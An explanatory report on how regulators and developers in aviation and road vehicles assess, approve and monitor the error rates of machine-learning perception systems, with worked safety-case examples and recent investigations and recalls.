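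Aviation engineers assign each part of a system a design assurance level. Level A is for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, and the levels below it are for less serious failures. EASA will initially accept machine learning only below levels A and B. The first version of the joint standard covers only levels C and D. Being only one part of a larger system does not automatically lower a network's level.

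The cruising-altitude network is at level D. It does not interpret sensor data, so it is not a perception function, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The Issue Paper is also an agreement about evidence, not a certificate for a finished product.

Research on machine-learning perception is ahead of approved products. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that some machine-learning functions, including a network that classifies runway signs, can fit into existing assurance processes up to level C. Developers may therefore be able to produce suitable evidence, but this does not mean that an authority has approved such a system for use.

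Predictions of the first approvals have been optimistic. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. According to a background note to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager thought a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. But EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists no such approval among the agency's recent activities, and still describes developers as exploring AI assistance for aircrew.

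The amount of testing needed helps explain why the authorities are starting with the lower levels. Pai's objective for a minor hazard is at most one faulty warning per 1,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes about 3,000 flight hours without a failure, while demonstrating a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour takes about 3 billion.

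## How do road-vehicle approvals use generalisation evidence?

Neither the ISO standards for road vehicles nor the main vehicle regulations set a limit on a perception network's generalisation error. The manufacturer chooses its own limit and argues in a safety case that its tests support that limit. In Europe, an authority reviews that argument before a driverless vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

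### What the ISO standards require

Suppose a car that uses a neural network for perception fails to brake for a wheelchair user on a wet road at night. A damaged memory chip may have altered the network's weights. Alternatively, every part may have worked as designed, but the network did not recognise the wheelchair, perhaps because its training images contained too few wheelchairs. Engineers use different standards to address these two causes.

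ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a damaged chip. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard gives numerical targets for random hardware failures, but for software it prescribes development and test methods instead of failure rates. A detector that misses 8% of pedestrians with all its parts intact has no fault as ISO 26262 uses the term.

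ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, either because the system performs too poorly or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers try to find hazardous scenarios, then remove or reduce the danger in each. The wheelchair user on a wet night is an unknown hazardous scenario until a test reveals it. The maker can then retrain the network and test it again, or exclude such conditions from the ODD. ISO 21448 requires numerical criteria for the remaining risk but leaves the maker to choose the values. The 5% limit on missed pedestrians would be one such value.

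ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI elements in road vehicles. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard.) According to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), an overview by a safety engineer, developers have to define the ODD and show that the vehicle enforces its boundaries while driving. They also have to document the quality and origin of the training data, and how they checked that the model generalises beyond that data. They need evidence, too, that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions.

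This comes closest to what EASA requires in aviation, but ISO/PAS 8800 sets no minimum accuracy. None of the three documents is a law, and following them does not by itself allow a maker to sell a car.

### A safety case for the braking system

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence that someone can check. For the invented car, the broad claim is that the braking system creates no unreasonable risk on paved town roads at up to 60 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain. A short version of the argument could look like this.

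| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car detects faults in the camera, computer and brakes, and responds safely | Fault trees, hardware failure rates, tests with deliberate faults |
| 2 | The car still stops in time if the detector misses a pedestrian in six frames in a row | Closed-loop simulation, checked on a test track |
| 3 | In use, the detector misses a pedestrian for longer than that in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 | No such run of misses in 3,000 independent test encounters |
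| 4 | In use, the car brakes hard for no reason at most once in 10,000 hours | No such event in 30,000 hours of test driving |
| 5 | The test encounters and test drives represent conditions in use | The ODD, traffic counts, test results for each condition |
| 6 | The labels are right, the developers kept the test data separate, and the car carries the network they tested | Data records, repeated labelling, software version checks |

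ISO 26262 applies mainly to claim 1, ISO 21448 to claims 2 to 4, and ISO/PAS 8800 to claims 5 and 6. The claims don't include the 5% limit on the miss rate per image because claim 3 uses a measure more directly related to the danger.

The maker would also have to justify the figures of 1 in 1,000 and once in 10,000 hours. A long run of misses causes a collision only if the driver also fails to brake, in which case a car without the system would have hit the pedestrian too. That argument is weaker if drivers pay less attention because they trust the system. It doesn't apply to false braking, because the system itself creates that danger.

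Claims 3 and 4 are about future driving, but their evidence comes from past tests. The argument therefore assumes that the detector generalises, and claim 5 has to support that assumption. Suppose 2% of encounters after deployment are of a kind the test did not include, such as encounters with wheelchair users at night. The 3,000 successful encounters provide no evidence about these. If the detector fails in all of them, the overall failure rate could be 0.98 × 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%, or 21 times the claimed limit. If it fails in a tenth of them, the rate could still be 0.3%.

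Another 3,000 encounters of the familiar kinds would barely change this result. The maker would have to test the missing kind or show that it is much rarer than 2%. A coverage measure or a label-free accuracy estimate could help the maker decide where to test. A PAC-Bayes bound or a sharpness measure would add little support for claim 5, since neither depends on the new conditions.

### What European authorities check

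European vehicle law uses type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer sells it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for vehicles that drive themselves, covering those that carry passengers or goods in a predefined area, travel along a predefined route, or park automatically. The invented braking system falls outside these rules because a driver remains in charge. UN Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking in ordinary cars and relies on track tests with vehicle and pedestrian targets.

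The EU regulation defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk when nothing in the system is broken. The causes of such risk that it lists include perception errors, such as missed or false detections, as well as fog, low sun and foreseeable misuse. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Vehicles must also detect and respond to relevant road users, such as wheelchair users and people on scooters.

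But the regulation sets no miss rate for any of them. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology. A footnote gives an indicative, non-binding figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation for the whole vehicle. By the rule of three, showing this rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death.

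The manufacturer then submits its test scenarios, methods and results to the authority, together with a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The form has an entry for the uncertainty of the results, but doesn't prescribe a way to calculate it. A company could therefore report a small sampling error from millions of simulated trips without estimating how much the simulation differs from real driving. The authority or its technical service would have to notice the omission and ask about it.

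The vehicle must also detect when it is leaving its ODD and come to a safe stop. This helps to enforce the generalisation assumption, because a network tested only in dry weather will not have to operate in heavy rain. However, the conditions that the regulation lists, such as rain, fog, light and road type, don't include everything that can cause a detector to make errors. For example, a new kind of electric scooter can appear on a dry, sunny day within the ODD.

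Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that type approval under this regulation never resolves the uncertainty about how such vehicles behave. Instead, regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on the market. Eriksson identifies three changes from earlier vehicle regulation:

- ODDs limit where and when the vehicles may drive themselves.
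- Scenario tests judge the behaviour of the whole system, not the mechanisms of its components.
- On-road testing and surveillance after sale remove the boundary between testing and deployment.

In Eriksson's view, this makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

Until 2026, the EU limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for 3,000 hours a year, they would take almost seven years to accumulate 30 million hours without a death, which supports the claim that uncertainty remains. But some uncertainty remains after any finite test, so this alone does not show that approval is wrong. Eriksson's criticism is strongest where nobody has stated how large the remaining uncertainty is or what result would lead the authority to withdraw approval.

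The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since lifted the limit on vehicle numbers for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. In return, manufacturers must pass additional tests, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of their kind. The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals under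 a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries with other systems, such as the United States.

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, although Connected Automated Driving gave the period as about one month. Unless more than a fifth of the countries object, the regulation will take effect when the six months end, around 30 January 2027. The notice identifies the full text as document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137.

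The drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise says that the global regulation has no single performance threshold. Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

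Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* explains that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general comparison and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. How they apply it can change the result considerably. Suppose human drivers have 10 serious crashes per 100 million kilometres, and drunk, tired or distracted drivers cause 4 of them while driving a tenth of the distance. The other drivers then have 6 crashes in 90 million kilometres, or 6.7 per 100 million. A system with 8 per 100 million would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful ones.

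Experts have not settled which objects a system must detect. At a meeting in May 2026, they considered including animals in the definition of other road users, and some asked whether a system would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to continue the discussion. The definition affects perception tests because testers cannot calculate a miss rate without deciding which objects count as missed. Final drafts of further amendments are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

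### China and the United States

China has a new mandatory standard for cars that control steering and speed while the driver supervises. Monika (2026), in *BYD gains safety-management certification ahead of China’s mandatory L2 standard*, reports that the authorities approved GB 47955-2026 on 27 June and that it will take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that drive in one lane, drive in several lanes or follow a navigation route. Its core requirements match international rules, but it adds test scenarios for China's more varied traffic. It also requires the car to monitor the driver, who remains responsible. A standalone braking system, like the invented one in this report, does not control steering, so it would need other rules.

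The standard will apply to cars with combined driver assistance, which made up 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in the first part of 2026. With so many cars, rare perception errors matter even though a driver is present. If a million cars each had one dangerous error every 10 years that the driver failed to correct, there would be about 100,000 such errors a year.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a vehicle before sale. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars. The UN's global regulation has no direct effect on American manufacturers unless the government writes it into national rules. The United States told the World Forum that it intended to publish the draft for public comment, according to a session record from GlobalAutoRegs. For now, under the federal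 system, the company that made a perception module largely decides whether it is good enough.

### How Waymo decides on a release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, decides whether its system is ready to deploy. The paper divides the evidence into layers for hardware, driving behaviour and operations. Waymo examines all the evidence for the ODD in which it wants to deploy and combines the results with engineering judgement. Its own safety staff and senior managers make the decision.

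*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues, 2025) gives guidelines for approving each new software release. Under these guidelines, the company decides by assessing the risk that would remain if it deployed the release. The criteria include the predicted risk of collisions and results from collision avoidance tests. Favarò and colleagues wrote the criteria to suit any technical design, so other developers could use them too.

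Approval criteria that suit any design cannot include a miss rate for a pedestrian detector, because an end-to-end network may not have a separate detector. Perception evidence can therefore come from tests of components before engineers assemble a release, or from driving tests of the whole system, where perception errors can affect how the vehicle drives. However, if a simulation of the whole system gives the planner a perfect list of nearby objects, the predicted collision risk leaves out every collision that a missed pedestrian would cause.

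Outsiders can judge from the guidelines whether Waymo considers the right questions. The guidelines describe methods but omit the company's numerical thresholds, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular release was close to them.

### What a certificate for emergency braking covers

On 22 October 2026, the German testing company TÜV SÜD gave Mobileye, which supplies camera-based driver assistance, a certificate for its automatic emergency braking. According to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026), the auditors confirmed that Mobileye's development process complies with ISO 21448. They examined how the company identifies, assesses and reduces risks, including those from the limits of its sensors and perception. The announcement gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate.

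A sound process can still produce a product that is not good enough. Suppose the maker of the invented system follows one certified process for two detectors. The first misses 3% of pedestrians in the intended city. The second misses 8%, because the new city has more cyclists and darker streets. Only the first meets the 5% limit. A good process should stop the second detector before release, and the auditor can check that the process includes a step for this, but a buyer still can't learn the miss rate from the certificate.

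An audit can reveal problems that a reported error rate does not show. If a company tested 20 detectors and reported only the one that passed, perhaps by luck, an auditor who examined the records could find the other 19 tests.

BYD, a Chinese car maker, received a similar certificate in July 2026 for how it manages the safety of driver assistance. As Monika explains, it covers the company's development, production and validation processes, not every car or software version. It does not approve future software updates either. This matters especially for perception, because retraining a network can change its errors even if the company follows the same procedure.

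### Whole-vehicle tests or detector error rates?

Whole-vehicle tests show an authority directly whether the car stops. The authority can run them on any design, including end-to-end networks, without access to the weights. A few well-chosen runs can also expose systematic design faults, such as a camera that cannot see the bottom of a ramp.

However, these runs give little evidence of how often a car will fail. In part of the EU's valet parking tests, the car must stop before an object placed in each of up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or on a ramp. Even if the eight runs were independent and chosen at random, passing all of them would show only that the failure rate is below about 31% at 95% confidence. A car that failed in 5% of such situations would have a 66% chance of passing all eight. Manufacturers also know the scenarios in advance, though the authority can add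 others from the ODD.

The test uses the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies its size. If a system cannot detect a crawling child, a test with an object larger than the child will not reveal this. The authority therefore needs to check the specified size against the people who might be in a car park.

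Component tests can include thousands of real people with different sizes, clothing and postures, which makes them much better for estimating how often perception fails. But an authority could not simply set one maximum miss rate for every manufacturer, because the rate changes with the vehicle's operating conditions and the confidence threshold, and it does not show how long misses last.

Component results would be more useful if every manufacturer had to report them in a comparable way but could justify the limit for its own vehicle. For a pedestrian detector, the report could give the number of independent encounters, how the company selected them, the confidence threshold and the longest runs of misses in each main condition. The EU form already has space for performance and test results, but it prescribes no such format. An authority could use these figures to choose its own track tests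 in the conditions where the detector performs worst or there is the least evidence. It could also calculate how much of the claimed safety depends on untested conditions.

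## How is a generalisation estimate checked after release?

A miss rate from a pre-release test applies only as long as the network, the camera and the conditions of use stay as they were in the test. Once the cars are on the road, the maker can watch for unfamiliar images or for changes in the incoming data as a whole. These checks need no labels, but they do not measure how often the detector is wrong. To measure that, the maker can label a small random sample of images from the fleet, though confirming a serious rise in the miss rate can take hundreds of labelled pedestrians.

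### What can change while the software stays the same

The predicted miss rate of 3% for the family car assumes that the detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 12% at night, and that 10% of encounters happen at night. Any of these figures can change without a software update. A taxi firm may buy the cars and drive them mostly in the evening. Scratches on the windscreen may raise the miss rate in low sun, and a new kind of scooter may raise it in all weathers.

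The mix of conditions is the easiest to check, because the car can record the time and weather whenever it reports a pedestrian. With these miss rates, the overall rate reaches the 5% limit when 30% of encounters happen at night. Only about 28% of the encounters in the car's log would then be at night, because the detector misses more people at night and the car doesn't log the people it misses, so the maker should set its warning level at 28%. This check can't detect a change in the miss rates themselves.

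### Alarms for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each image differs from the training data, for example by using the network's confidence or internal features, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also causes more false alarms on familiar ones. Researchers therefore often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar test images. The result depends on which unfamiliar images the testers chose. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), for example, compares monitors on five types of out-of-distribution data, but a car can encounter other types on the road.

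Even a good monitor for unfamiliar scenes gives mostly false alarms if those scenes are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 100 of 100,000 scenes are unfamiliar, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. A driver who got a warning each time would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

The network can also interpret an unfamiliar image correctly or make an error on a familiar one. For example, the car might meet 10,000 pedestrians with the following results.

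| Scene | Detector finds the pedestrian | Detector misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,500 | 300 |
| Unfamiliar | 160 | 40 |

A monitor that recognised every unfamiliar scene would flag all 200 of them, including the 160 in which the detector finds the pedestrian. It would give no warning of the 300 misses, out of 340, that happen in familiar scenes, perhaps because the person is far away or half hidden. Monitors that rely on the network's confidence miss mistakes the network makes with high confidence, as do many methods that estimate accuracy without labels.

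### Comparing batches of images with SafeML

SafeML compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data, instead of judging each image separately. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes how it works. The monitor collects recent inputs in a buffer and measures some feature of them, such as brightness. For each value $v$, it calculates the share of inputs at or below $v$, written $F(v)$, and compares this with the share in the training data. One common measure of the distance between the two is the largest difference:

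$$D = \max_v \big|F_{\text{train}}(v) - F_{\text{new}}(v)\big|$$

Suppose 30% of the training images and 55% of the 200 images in the buffer are darker than a certain level, and the difference is smaller at every other level. The distance is then 0.25. To check whether chance could explain this, the monitor draws many random batches of 200 images from the training data and measures the distance for each. A distance this large would almost never occur by chance with 200 independent images, but it would occur about one time in seven with 20.

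The user also sets a threshold distance, below which the system may trust the network's answers. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) explains that SafeML can ask a person to step in when the distance is above this threshold. DIN SPEC 92005, a German industry specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites the method. However, *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that tuning the threshold remains a challenge. A brightness distance of 0.25 has no fixed relation to the miss rate, so the maker would need labelled data from several places to find which distances go with a miss rate above 5%.

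At ten images a second, a buffer of 200 consecutive video images covers only 20 seconds of one street, which will differ from the whole training set even in the home city. The maker would do better to fill the buffer with single images from many trips. The choice of feature also matters, because having more wheelchair users on the streets hardly changes the brightness of the images. Some versions of SafeML instead use the network's internal features, which may respond to such changes if the network has learned features that distinguish wheelchairs.

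### An alarm for the error rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether errors have become more common, and ignore changes in the data that do no harm. Their method needs the right answers for at least some of the inputs, though these can arrive late. It calculates an upper confidence limit $\hat{U}_S$ on the error rate before release and, after each new label, a lower limit $\hat{L}_T^{(t)}$ on the error rate in use. It raises an alarm when

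$$\hat{L}_T^{(t)} > \hat{U}_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the rise that the maker will tolerate. The maker can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit, such as 5%.

An ordinary confidence limit would not work here, because it is valid only if it is calculated once. If the maker recalculates it after every label, chance will eventually push it over the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated repeated checks using limits meant to give at most 10% false alarms. The ordinary limit soon exceeded that rate, while their limit stayed within it.

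One of their methods works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, the maker starts with a score of 1. For each labelled pedestrian, it multiplies the score by 2 if the detector missed the person and by 0.947 if it found them. If the true miss rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the bet is fair. With fair bets, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The maker can therefore check the score as often as it likes and raise the alarm at 20, with at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm.

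The score reaches 20 after about 160 pedestrians on average if the true miss rate is 10%, and after about 570 if it is 8%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds a shorter expected delay when the rise in error is larger.

A long record of good performance can delay the alarm. If the detector misses 3% of the first 500 pedestrians, the score falls to about 1 in 7 million. If the miss rate later rises to 10%, detecting the rise would take more than 900 pedestrians. To avoid this delay, the maker can start a new test at every pedestrian and raise the alarm as soon as any test reaches the threshold. This method will eventually raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, at least 10,000 labelled pedestrians pass on average before a false alarm. Detecting a rise to 10% then takes at most about 460 pedestrians, or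 between four and five weeks at 100 labelled encounters a week.

The labelled encounters must be a random sample of all encounters. If the cars upload only scenes in which the detector reported someone, the sample leaves out people the detector missed completely. If they upload only scenes in which the driver braked hard, the sample contains far too many misses. The maker could instead have each car save short clips at random times, and have annotators mark every pedestrian without seeing the detector's boxes. It could also add these results to the counts for each condition in a framework such as CUBICS.

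Podkopaev and Ramdas found that visible changes to images often did little harm. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently raise the error rate enough to trigger an alarm. Moving a digit within the image did, although this looks like the mildest change to a person. In another test, they added three levels of fog to small photographs, and only the heaviest was consistently harmful. A monitor for unfamiliar images might well have flagged all of these changes.

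### Glare, road works and dim clinics

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a possible failure of the visibility monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. FSD steers and brakes under a driver's supervision and uses only cameras to see the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added the monitor to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only just before impact. In some of them, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

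Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA moved the investigation to its next stage in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also thought that gaps in Tesla's data and labels could have caused crashes to be under-reported. NHTSA still describes the defect as alleged.

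In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the monitor's true and false positives and negatives, its thresholds, and the number of images with fog, glare or dust in its training, validation and test data. It also asked for the miles driven with FSD each month. Outsiders need the image counts to tell how well Tesla's tests covered these conditions, and the mileage to turn nine crashes into a failure rate. The agency also asked why Tesla had changed the warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its sound, because a correct warning only helps if the driver notices it.

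Perception errors were a possible cause of a recall of Waymo's driverless taxis. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars had driven past signs closing the ramps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons, which are that the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or that they failed to recognise the construction zone. The defect description joins the two with "and/or", so it does not show how many incidents involved perception errors.

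In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars that could slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A monitor of missed detections would not have caught this fault, because the cars had detected the water. On the day of the first incident, Waymo restricted the cars' operation in bad weather and changed their maps, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. This response is still relevant to perception, because narrowing the ODD in this way is much faster than retraining a network.

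A system can also fail by rejecting too many inputs. Google developed a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in eleven clinics in Thailand, based on observation and interviews with nurses. The system refused to grade poor-quality images, and in the first months it rejected about a fifth of the images it received, partly because of poor lighting in the clinics.

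An accuracy figure for the accepted images doesn't reveal this problem. A network that rejects 20% of all images and grades 95% of the rest correctly gives a correct grade for only 76% of all images. The rejection rate also doesn't show how many of the rejected images a specialist could have read.

A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. The study referred 31.5% of its 7,651 patients to a specialist, some because their images were ungradable. Specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. Such checks provide the labels that a sequential test needs, so the error rate is much easier to monitor in a clinic than in a car.

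### What to test again after an update

Retraining a network changes its weights and therefore which people it misses. Suppose the old detector misses 120 of 4,000 test pedestrians. The new one finds 40 of those 120 but misses 20 people whom the old one found, so the miss rate falls from 3% to 2.5%. But if the 20 new misses are all wheelchair users at night, the update has created a serious weakness that can't be seen in the average. The maker should therefore run both versions on the same encounters and examine every pedestrian whom only the old version found.

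In software engineering, a regression is the loss of something that used to work. NHTSA found the term used often in Tesla's internal documents and asked the company to define it and provide any comparisons between versions. It also asked whether changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility had affected the rate of missed detections.

How much old evidence the maker can keep depends on what has changed.

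| Change | What the maker can reuse | What it has to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Stored boxes and labels | Miss rate, false alarms and length of misses, recalculated from the stored boxes |
| Retrained network | Labelled encounters that the engineers did not use for training or tuning | All detector results, by condition, and the thresholds of the monitors |
| New camera or mounting | Simulations of how long a miss the car can tolerate, if the controller is unchanged | All detector results, on images from the new camera |
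| New tracker or controller | The detector's results for each image | Closed-loop behaviour and the tolerable length of a miss |
| Larger ODD | Results for the old conditions | Miss rate in the new conditions, and the overall rate with the new mix |

The monitors have to be rechecked after the network is retrained, because many of them use its confidence or internal features. A score that used to indicate an unfamiliar image may be normal for the new version. The sequential test also has to start again, because its labelled encounters show how often the old detector failed. The old version's record can only support confidence in the new one before the new one has test results of its own.

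With frequent updates, test results also become less reliable each time engineers reuse the same encounters. The maker can solve this problem by reserving some of the random clips from the fleet for testing before anyone looks at the results. To support claim 3 of the safety case, the maker would need about 3,000 new encounters for each release, and none could contain too long a run of misses.
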